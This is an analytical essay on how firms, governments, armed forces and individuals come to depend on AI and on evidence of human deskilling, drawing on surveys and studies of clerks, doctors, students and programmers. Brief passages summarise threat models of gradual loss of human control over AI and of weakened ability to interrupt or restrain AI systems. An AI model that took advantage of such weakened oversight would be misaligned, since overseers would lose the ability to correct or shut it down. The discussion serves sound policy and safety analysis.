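The insurer that uses AI to draft letters to claimants can find the AI harder to give up once it has cut staff. In an invented example, the firm must send 200 letters a day and once had ten clerks who each wrote 20. A clerk who only checks AI drafts can deal with 100 a day, so the firm now needs two. If it lost the AI overnight, those two could write 40 letters a day and the backlog would grow by 160 a day, or 3,200 in a month of 20 working days. Had the firm never adopted AI, it would still have ten clerks and no backlog.

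The insurer has probably changed the work around the letters too. It may have promised customers a reply within a day, thrown out the old templates and connected the drafts to its payment system. These changes made sense while the AI was running, but the insurer would have to reverse them before clerks could work in the old way.

A team of ten clerks can shrink to about six in three years without layoffs if 15% leave each year and the firm does not replace them. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that 26% of the small and medium-sized businesses it surveyed had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of AI. They were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off.

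Surveys of job losses miss much of firms' dependence on AI. In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% saw no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. That is good evidence against mass dismissals, but an insurer that used AI to take on twice as many customers with the same ten clerks would also report no change. If it then lost the AI, its clerks could serve only half its customers, and it could not quickly shed the other half.

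*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* offers a better clue to where dependence lies. Firms that used AI in more business functions, and invested more in reorganising around it, were more likely to report job cuts. After controlling for both factors, the researchers found no link between job cuts and employees' use of AI for individual tasks. An employee who polishes emails with a chatbot can go back to writing them unaided, but a department that has reorganised its work and lost staff would find it harder to give AI up. For now, 66% of the firms that use AI say they use it only to assist with tasks.

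Outside contractors are also part of a firm's fallback capacity. Frequent users in the PYMNTS survey estimated that using AI in place of outside help saved them the equivalent of 16% of revenue. One small firm that gave up AI could probably go back to its bookkeeper, but if thousands of firms tried at the same time, many of the bookkeepers would already have moved to other work.

Data can tie a firm to its supplier, to AI itself, or to both. If the insurer's past letters and instructions sit in one supplier's system, and the supplier makes them hard to export, switching to another supplier becomes harder. If staff stop filing documents because an AI search tool finds whatever they ask for, the insurer comes to depend on AI itself. It still owns the documents and could search them with another company's tool, but a clerk could not search that much unsorted text by hand.

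Firms have gone furthest with AI in software. In October 2026, engineering accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could trace to a purpose. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which its engineers then reviewed, and six months later it put the share above 30%. Google's figures measure how much of the code AI generated, but not how long engineers would have needed to write it themselves or whether the engineers who approved it understand it well enough to repair it.

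Code also differs from letters because it keeps running after the AI that wrote it has gone. A firm that gave up its AI coding tools would therefore notice little at first. The difficulty would come later, when a program failed or a law changed and the staff had to alter thousands of lines that none of them had written. Programmers have always had this problem with code inherited from former colleagues, though a colleague can explain the code before leaving.

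### The pace of rivals

Competition can keep a firm using AI even if its staff have kept all their old skills. Suppose a firm produces 100 units without AI and 130 with it, and sells each for one euro. Its rivals adopt AI too, and competition pushes the price down to 80 cents. The firm now earns 104 euros with AI and would earn only 80 without it, even if its output returned to 100.

A firm that had never adopted AI would also earn 80, so the lower price is not part of the excess exit cost. Competition mainly prevents firms from giving up AI one at a time. If a government passed a law making every firm give it up at once, the price would recover, but the firms would still lack clerks and their files would still be unsorted.

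Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that this pressure already pushes organisations to automate decisions and cut human oversight. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey describe weaker pressure. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. A firm could survive falling that far behind its rivals, but the figure is an average, and a software start-up competing with the heavy spenders in Ramp's data would probably have far more to lose.

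### Governments

A government department can take a long time to adopt AI and even longer to give it up. In the United States, a federal agency can generally use a cloud service only after it has passed a security review under the FedRAMP programme, which has often taken a year or more. An approved supplier has an advantage over one still waiting, however good the newcomer's product. Low prices can add to that advantage. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for one dollar per agency for a year, and Anthropic made a similar offer. In Arthur's model, a small subsidy to the first adopters can determine what later ones choose, which is why such offers may be worth making.

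Procurement and security approval mostly make it harder to change supplier. An agency with several approved suppliers can move between them. When the Pentagon decided in 2026 to remove Claude, Anthropic's model, it could still use other companies' AI. Staffing more directly affects how hard it is to give up AI altogether. The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that May that better technology, including AI, would help it to keep collecting tax. In Britain, ministers planning to cut departments' running costs by 15% by 2030 also pointed to AI.

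Cutting staff in expectation of AI is riskier than cutting them after it has been shown to work. The insurer cut clerks once the drafts were good enough. A tax office that loses its examiners first gives up part of its fallback capacity before it knows whether the AI can do the work. If the AI performs poorly, the office may still have to keep it, because a poor system may be better than having nobody to do the work. The office also cannot drop the task, as a firm can drop an unprofitable product, because the law requires it to process every return.

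Ministers would keep the legal power to cancel the system throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes that formal authority from effective control, which weakens when an organisation has no workable alternative. The paper adds that this weakening is avoidable, because independent fallback systems, experienced staff and rehearsed changeover procedures make an AI system easier to interrupt.

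Many governments also rely on foreign companies. A European ministry that uses an American model in an American company's data centre depends on the supplier and on what the American government allows that supplier to do. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions against him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. The case still made European officials worry that another country could switch off software they rely on.

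A government can reduce its dependence on a foreign AI supplier by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers, since the supplier cannot easily take the model back. But a ministry that moved all its work to such a model would need AI just as much as before, and might feel safe enough to abandon more of its manual procedures.

Dependence also affects whether governments can restrain AI development. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could take away that ability, and rates society's dependence on AI as "difficult" to reverse, the middle of three grades. Barnett argues that voters and officials will see the immediate losses from restraint more clearly than the danger it prevents, and that investors are already building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. But the paper's plan would ban only large new training runs.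 People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous, so the main losers would be those who had counted on better models.

### Armed forces

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that armed forces will become unable to give up AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The argument starts with the economy, where managers who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those who accept it. AI-run operations then move too fast for people to follow, so keeping up takes more AI. AI systems progress from writing emails to running departments and supply chains, and people lose the skills to take the work back. Eventually society cannot switch the systems off without losing its livelihood.

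In the military version, a force without AI would lose to a force that has it, so removing AI would endanger the country. Control passes to the machines gradually, without anyone having to seize power, as officers and officials make small decisions that each save time or money. Hendrycks and colleagues think this future is likely, but they offer no measurements of how far it has come.

They also doubt that states would agree to a voluntary moratorium, under which the major powers would pause development if an AI system proved able to do something dangerous, such as hacking. They argue that armed forces want those abilities, and that without a way to check on one another, each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Barnett is more hopeful that states could check on one another, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites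 under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

Military practice partly supports the argument and partly contradicts it. Armed forces expect an enemy to attack their equipment, so they keep manual methods for many tasks. Soldiers still learn to use a map and compass. The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s and brought the training back in the 2010s, partly because an enemy can jam satellite signals. Sometimes a force gives up newer equipment altogether. Ten sailors died when the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017. Investigators partly blamed confusing touchscreen controls, and the Navy decided to return its destroyers to mechanical throttles.

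These examples are evidence that an armed force doesn't simply forget how to work without its machines, but they involve tasks that a person can do more slowly and still do well enough. A ship can stay on course even if its officer needs several minutes to fix its position by the stars. But a missile attack leaves only seconds to respond, which is why the US Navy has carried the Phalanx gun since 1980, which can detect and fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a human command. A manual backup is of little use for a task like that, because the enemy sets the pace. The argument of Hendrycks and colleagues is strongest if AI turns more of war, including planning and the choice of targets, into tasks of this kind.

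The effect of backups also depends on whether one state gives up AI or several do. Suppose two rival states each have a military strength of 130 with AI. Without it, the first would fall to 100 because it still practices its manual procedures, while the second would fall to 85 because it has neglected them.

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep AI | 130 | 130 |
| Only the first withdraws | 100 | 130 |
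| Only the second withdraws | 130 | 85 |
| Both withdraw | 100 | 85 |

Neither state can safely withdraw alone, since even the one with good backups would have 100 against its rival's 130. If both withdrew, the state with good backups would be ahead by 15, so the other has a reason to refuse an agreement it might have accepted when its own staff were still in practice. It might agree if the treaty allowed several years for retraining. Good backups could still make it easier for rivals to give up AI together.

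States have disarmed alone at least once. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, which went on to run a large secret programme. The United States could do this because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and saw little use for biological weapons on the battlefield. AI is useful in almost every branch of an armed force, so a state that renounced it alone would give up far more. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully bring AI into command, even though they warn about the possible consequences.

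### Individuals

More Americans use AI outside work than at work. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) cites a quarterly survey in which the share of adults using generative AI outside work rose from 36% in August 2024 to 50% in November 2025. Over the same period, the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33% to 41%.

The *Student Generative AI Survey* (2025), from the British think tank the Higher Education Policy Institute, found that 92% of undergraduates used AI in some form and 88% had used it for assessed work, but only 18% had put AI-generated text directly into that work. Students who ask a chatbot to explain a theorem and students who submit an essay it wrote both count as users, but only the second group is likely to struggle in an exam without it.

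*Brainrot* (2026) defines over-reliance as handing tasks to AI excessively and at the expense of one's own abilities. It also distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a chatbot's answers and still use it for everything because it is quick. Telling such people that AI makes mistakes may have little effect, much as information about buses does little to change the habits of people who drive to work.

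The habit of using AI can become harder to break over time. In Grey and Segerie's account, each decision to use AI is reasonable but makes it slightly harder to act without it the next time. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that people who let AI do their thinking may lose the ability to judge when to trust it. The paper contrasts this with narrower tools, where losing some skill may be acceptable if the tool is reliable. Chatbots can take over writing, reasoning and judgement together, and they are not yet reliable at every one of these tasks.

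A worker may also depend on AI because of other people's expectations. If an employer sets targets that assume everyone drafts with a chatbot, even an employee who can still write well will miss the targets without one. This dependence would end if the employer changed the targets.

Individuals can also come to rely on AI emotionally. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published a survey of about 2,000 British adults in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A third of them had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Four percent of British adults would be around two million people. The survey does not show how many of these daily users would struggle without AI, which may depend on whether they have anyone else to talk to.

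For these users, changing models can be almost as hard as giving up AI. The insurer can use any model that writes its letters correctly, but a person who has confided in one chatbot for a year may feel that its replacement is a stranger. This is why some users protested when companies retired older models. A better or cheaper model does not make up for the personal loss.

### "AI Lock-In" at three levels

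In *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues call these kinds of dependence AI Lock-In. They define it as excessive reliance on AI that erodes human skills, leaves people less able to function independently and makes whole systems vulnerable when AI fails or someone tampers with it. They see it emerging at the individual, societal and national levels, from one person's fading skills to the failure of a country's infrastructure, and warn that service disruptions or a conflict between states could make it much worse. They also propose ways to prepare at each level.

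The paper argues from detailed scenarios, which can show how one failure might lead to another. For example, if the staff of many hospitals had stopped practising the same task, a single supplier's failure could become a national emergency. But the scenarios do not show how many hospitals are in that position or how likely such a failure is. The surveys above do not settle this either, since most count users and none tested whether firms or people could do the work unaided. Kim and colleagues' claim that lock-in is already in progress is therefore plausible for some heavy users but unproven for whole countries.

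Kim and colleagues' definition also differs from the economists' idea of lock-in, in which people stay with a technology they would not choose afresh. Their definition concerns what happens when AI suddenly becomes unavailable. A hospital might cope badly with a one-day failure but still be able to give up AI over two years, by retraining its staff and restoring its paper records. Another might cope with the failure by postponing routine work, but never be able to afford to rehire all the staff it would need to give up AI permanently.

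## Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

A hospital that plans to give up AI needs to know how well its staff can still work without it. Deskilling is when a person's skill declines because a tool now does the work. Never-skilling is when a person never acquires the skill because a tool did the work during training. People may also have the skill but make less effort because they are used to a machine catching what they miss.

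Suppose three of the insurer's clerks each write only 12 letters on a day when the AI is down. Ann used to write 20 a day but is out of practice. Ben joined after the AI arrived and has only ever checked drafts. Carla could still write 20 but spends the day waiting for the AI to come back. The insurer's records look the same for all three. A bonus for finishing 20 letters would probably get Carla to write 20 that afternoon, but Ann would need practice and Ben would need training.

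Researchers face the same difficulty as the insurer, and what they can detect depends on whom they test and when.

| Who takes the test, and when | What a poor result can show |
|---|---|
| Experienced workers without AI, while they still use it on other days | Deskilling or less effort |
| Experienced workers without AI, some time after it has gone | Deskilling that has lasted |
| Learners without AI, after researchers randomly gave it to some of them during practice | Never-skilling |
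| Anyone, while the AI is running | Less effort or too much trust, but not a loss of skill |

A study also needs a baseline. The best baseline for estimating excess exit cost is similar people who never had AI. Comparing the same people before and after is next best, but it is unreliable if something else changed in the meantime.

### Pilots and drivers

Psychologists were studying how automation affects skills in aviation long before chatbots. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even though they rarely did so at work. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. How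 well they kept these mental skills seemed to depend on how closely they followed what the automation was doing. Casner's group had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so they could not say how much skill anyone had lost.

A 2020 study by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot came closer to measuring a loss. They tested the spatial memory of 50 drivers and found that those who had relied more on satellite navigation did worse when they had to find their own way. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years after the first test, the heavier users had declined more. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) gives the correlation as −0.68, but with only 13 people the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. The drivers also chose how much to use satellite navigation, so people whose memory was already getting worse may have turned to it more. Dahmani and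 Bohbot thought this unlikely, because the heavy users had not rated their own sense of direction as poor.

All of these pilots had learned to fly before they handed most of the work to a computer, but students who use a chatbot often hand over work they have not yet learned to do.

### Students who practise with a chatbot

The best evidence of never-skilling comes from a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment there with nearly a thousand students in mathematics classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised it, and then they sat an exam without any help. Some practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same GPT-4 model with instructions to give hints instead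 of answers. Teachers had also supplied GPT Tutor with the solution to each problem and the mistakes students usually made.

The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the results relative to the students without AI, whose scores are set to 100 here.

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | Close to 100 |

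The GPT Base group scored well in practice, so a teacher who looked only at those scores would have missed the harm. Bastani and colleagues concluded that these students had used the chatbot as a crutch, often asking it for the answer. GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised with textbooks, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice.

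The 17% loss is close to a direct measurement of excess exit cost, because the comparison group never had AI. But the experiment covered only a few hours of teaching in one school, and the exam came straight after the practice, so we can't tell whether the students would have caught up by the end of the year. GPT-4 was also weaker than the models students use today, and GPT Base solved only about half of the problems correctly. A better model would mislead students less often, but it would also give them less reason to work through a problem themselves.

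Other experiments confirm that AI can help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics problems. Those who received help that ChatGPT had written in advance improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who received none. The people who received help could read an explanation but could not ask the chatbot to solve the next problem for them.

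### Programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with adults who could already program. They did the study at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no obvious commercial reason to want the result they got. They asked 52 engineers, most of them junior, to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half had an AI assistant for two coding tasks, and the other half wrote the code by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

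The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) and other outlets reported this as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, which means the AI users scored about a quarter lower than the others. The AI users were only slightly faster, finishing in about 23 minutes compared with about 25 for the others, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

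The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a firm would need most if it lost its AI and had to repair its existing code. The engineers without AI ran into more errors as they worked, and The Decoder reports that this apparently helped them understand the library.

Quiz scores also varied widely among the AI users. Those who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, though, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able. The experiment had 26 people in each group, used one unfamiliar library and gave the quiz on the same day, so it is better evidence that AI can interfere with learning than of how large the effect is. It also tested a chat assistant, whereas coding agents that write and test a whole program leave a beginner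 with less to practise.

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The site's records do not show who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among typical users after ChatGPT's release, those who showed these signs one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

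Among users who went on to elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person, however, Yao found no clear link between signs of AI use and slower progress on the website. For those who had started competitive programming in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores, though the evidence was borderline. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, let through people who used it to practise more and kept out those who used it to avoid practising. If so, an exam without AI can protect the standard of the people who pass without improving the skills of those who fail.

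Yao's data fit other explanations too. The shift in how people practised did not coincide neatly with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and someone who solves more problems at the first attempt may simply be a better programmer. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so some users may have used AI to raise the ratings he used to measure skill, which would make the loss look smaller than it was.

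### Lawyers

Experience seems to affect what people get from AI. In an experiment that Yao describes, David Autor and colleagues gave practising patent lawyers an AI tool for three months and compared them with lawyers who did not have it. The tool improved their drafts while they used it. In a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than the comparison group. The junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly. Autor's group thinks the tool sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

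Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* reports that professors at Illinois Law School found that students who used chatbots were more prone to critical errors, and that the professors feared widespread deskilling among young lawyers. But those errors may have come from trusting the chatbot too much. Finding out whether the students had lost a skill or failed to gain one would require testing them without a chatbot.

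### Doctors who look for polyps

Studies of students and junior engineers can show never-skilling, where people fail to learn a skill in the first place, but studying deskilling requires people who were good at the job before AI arrived. The most cited study of such people is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes small growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

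*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors had been practising for almost 28 years on average. The system was on for some days and off for others, so they still did some examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, though the margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

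Much else changed in those six months. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the four centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first. The fall was also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as tends to happen when unusually good results return to normal. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a decline. They also point out that the later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, which should if anything have raised the rate.

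Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of these systems may have exaggerated the benefit, because doctors in the comparison group had already got worse at working unaided. But if AI helped and the only problem was a loss of unaided skill, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as the old rate without it. Detection may have fallen both with and without AI because the new patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors were busier and looked less carefully.

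Even if AI did cause the decline, it may not be deskilling. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years, and the doctors knew that the AI would be back within days. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused, and they cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people moved their eyes less when AI was also checking for polyps. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) add in a letter to the journal that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the examination, which is harmless as long as the AI is working. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to this and other letters, describing their work as hypothesis-generating and asking for better trials.

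### Did later studies find the same decline?

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. In Norway, thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not strictly comparable with the Polish ones.

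| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while AI was still in use on other days |
| Norwegian doctors, experienced (larger polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI had gone |
| Norwegian doctors, inexperienced (larger polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI had gone |

The two studies conflict less than the headlines suggest. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish study also measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but temporary.

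The results for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors are harder to interpret. On average, their examinations without AI at the end came 17 months later than those at the start, and the doctors would have improved in that time anyway. That improvement could hide a small loss of skill from using AI. Some of the doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. A comparison group that never used AI would have helped, but the study had none.

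Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied doctors who kept using AI for three years. A Japanese centre put AI in half of its examination rooms, and the doctors' detection rate in the other rooms did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced got better even when working without it. The result is reassuring, but this study too cannot separate the AI's effect from ordinary improvement over time, and it covers a single centre and left out beginners. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* is favourable but notes that some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI system.

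The detection rate may not capture all of a doctor's skill. Two Oxford researchers point out in a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), that the Japanese doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. That would be a problem with using AI, not a loss of skill, but a doctor's detection rate could then hold steady while the examination got worse.

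Colonoscopy is unusually easy to study because it has established measures of how often doctors find growths. There is very little evidence from elsewhere in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one direct piece of evidence for deskilling, the Polish study. On present evidence, it seems more likely that doctors look less carefully while they have AI than that they lose the ability to find polyps.

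### Brain activity and effort

The most famous study of AI and thinking, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, is also mainly about effort. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, who released it in 2025, recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the rest had no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

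Many newspapers took this to mean that ChatGPT damages the brain, which Kosmyna's group had not claimed. The group did describe a "cognitive debt", meaning harm to later thinking that builds up with repeated use. Their evidence came from a fourth session, in which 18 participants swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote without help showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written unaided all along.

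Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, two education researchers in Australia, objected that this comparison was unfair. The unaided group had practised writing that way three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time, so practice alone could explain the gap. In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues also criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and the inconsistent reporting of results. Even if the recordings are sound, weak brain activity is expected during an easy task and does not show that people have lost a skill. Finding that out would require testing them without ChatGPT.

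In a 2025 survey by Microsoft Research and Hank Lee, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, office workers said that AI made their tasks feel easier, according to Communications of the ACM. They had shifted from solving problems to gathering and combining the AI's answers. People who put less effort into solving problems may well get worse at it over time, but the survey did not test whether these workers had.

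### People who got better

Working with a machine can also build skills that people keep without it. Yao cites a study by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka that found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the benefit going to weaker players. Players can practise against a chess computer at any hour, but they still have to choose every move themselves, and tournaments ban computers during play.

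Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found something similar in a call centre where an AI assistant suggested replies for workers to send to customers. When the assistant stopped working, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. Some of the gain may have come from ordinary experience, and speed is only part of good service. But these workers had read thousands of suggested replies and seem to have learned from them. They had also kept talking to customers themselves, whereas the engineers who scored worst in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had left the coding to AI.

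### What nobody has measured

The experiments with students and engineers show that people can learn less when AI does their practice for them, at least on a narrow task and over a few hours. They also suggest that the harm depends on how people use AI. The evidence that experienced workers lose skills when they use AI is weaker, and the studies of doctors have mixed results.

No study has measured whether a whole profession has lost skill over many years. Park and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to four of the studies described here and to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, and they predict a sudden collapse in skill that would be very hard to reverse. But each of the four studies gave them only one measurement, and they compared the school scores with the spread of the internet, not with the use of AI. A proper test would measure how well the same kinds of workers perform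 without AI every few years and compare them with similar workers who had never used it. Workers who have never used AI get harder to find as it spreads, so researchers who want a baseline need to record one soon.

Such a study would also have to include newcomers, because a profession can lose skill even if none of its members do. In a hypothetical group of 100 doctors, everyone scores 100 on a test taken without AI. Each year three of them retire, and their replacements, who trained with AI, score 80. The group's average would fall to 94 after ten years and 88 after twenty, but retesting only the original doctors would show no decline.

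## Can lost skills and fallback capacity be rebuilt or preserved?

A workforce loses skill when people stop practising and when experienced people leave, and it regains skill through training. A firm that suddenly loses its AI has to manage with whatever skill its workers still have, and how long it struggles depends on how quickly training can rebuild that skill.

People who stop practising lose skill at very different rates. In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled several dozen studies of people who had learned a task and then not used it. After more than a year, the average person did worse than about nine in ten had done straight after training. Most of these people had only just learned the task, though, and older knowledge seems to last longer. In 1984 Harry Bahrick tested over 700 people on Spanish they had studied up to 50 years earlier. They had lost a lot in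 the first three to six years, then very little for about 25 years. Relearning is also usually quicker than learning, so Ann, the insurer's clerk who is out of practice, should get back to 20 letters a day sooner than Ben, who never learned to write them.

### Are enough young people learning the work?

Ann will retire one day, and the insurer will then depend on people like Ben. The best-known evidence that AI is reducing the supply of trainees is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University. It used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed jobs. Employment of older people in the same occupations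 held steady or grew. An August 2026 update found no widespread displacement of workers but put young people's employment in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

Other things changed at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change made software development more expensive for American firms. Advertisements for software jobs peaked in the first half of 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. The Stanford group compared workers within the same firm, which controls for anything that affects all of a firm's workers equally, and still found the gap when they left out technology companies. But this comparison cannot rule out that firms short of money, for whatever reason, may stop hiring beginners first.

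If high interest rates reduced hiring, it should recover as they fall, but if AI is the cause, the gap should widen as AI improves. The widening to 19% fits the AI explanation somewhat better, since the Federal Reserve was cutting rates in late 2025, although changes in the data or the method could account for some of it.

Even a lasting fall in hiring would shrink a profession slowly. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members with 30-year careers, so that about 33 retire each year and 33 beginners replace them. If hiring drops by 19%, 27 join each year. The profession would still have about 940 members after ten years, and it would take 30 years to shrink to 810. Over the first decade, whether the new members can work without AI matters more than their number.

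A firm may not notice that it is losing skills, a problem Rohde (2026) calls "capability masking" in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*. AI produces plausible work, managers conclude that it has replaced the people who used to do that work, and they hire fewer beginners. The harm appears years later, when something unusual breaks and few people understand the system. Rohde presents no new data, and some of his support comes from a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools that are now out of date. But his argument about training holds even if AI does the job well, because a firm whose AI writes excellent code has even less reason to hire beginners.

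### An aircraft factory loses its experience

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, measured how quickly a whole organisation can lose skill, using the labour hours for 238 of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The factory improved rapidly at first, and the 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours per plane then rose, reaching another peak in March 1980, after almost ten years of production.

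Demand for the plane was erratic, and Lockheed's output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year. The company laid workers off when orders fell and often had to train new ones when orders recovered. Under the union contract, senior workers could also claim other people's jobs, so a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Benkard tested other explanations, including a strike and the price of materials, but none fitted the data as well as a loss of experience at the factory.

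In his model, the factory's experience each month is 96% of the previous month's, plus the number of planes it has just built. Each halving of experience raises the labour needed for a plane by about half. Lockheed never stopped production completely, but the model suggests that only 61% of its experience would have survived a year without production.

| Length of stop | Extra labour on the next plane |
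|---|---|
| 6 months | 17% |
| 1 year | 36% |
| 2 years | 85% |

Recovery takes longer than the stop in production. If a factory building planes at a steady rate stopped for a year and then returned to the old rate, each plane would still take 19% more labour a year after the restart than before the stop. After two years, it would take 10% more.

These figures do not measure how fast a person forgets, because Benkard could not separate the effect of workers forgetting from the effect of workers leaving. He thought turnover explained much of the decline, so a firm that kept its staff would probably lose experience more slowly.

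Skills can also go out of date. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the TriStar, only about 70% of its experience carried over, and the first of these planes took about 25% more labour than the older version would have. The insurer's clerks could have the same problem if they went back to writing letters after five years and the policies, the law and the payment system had changed.

### Fogbank

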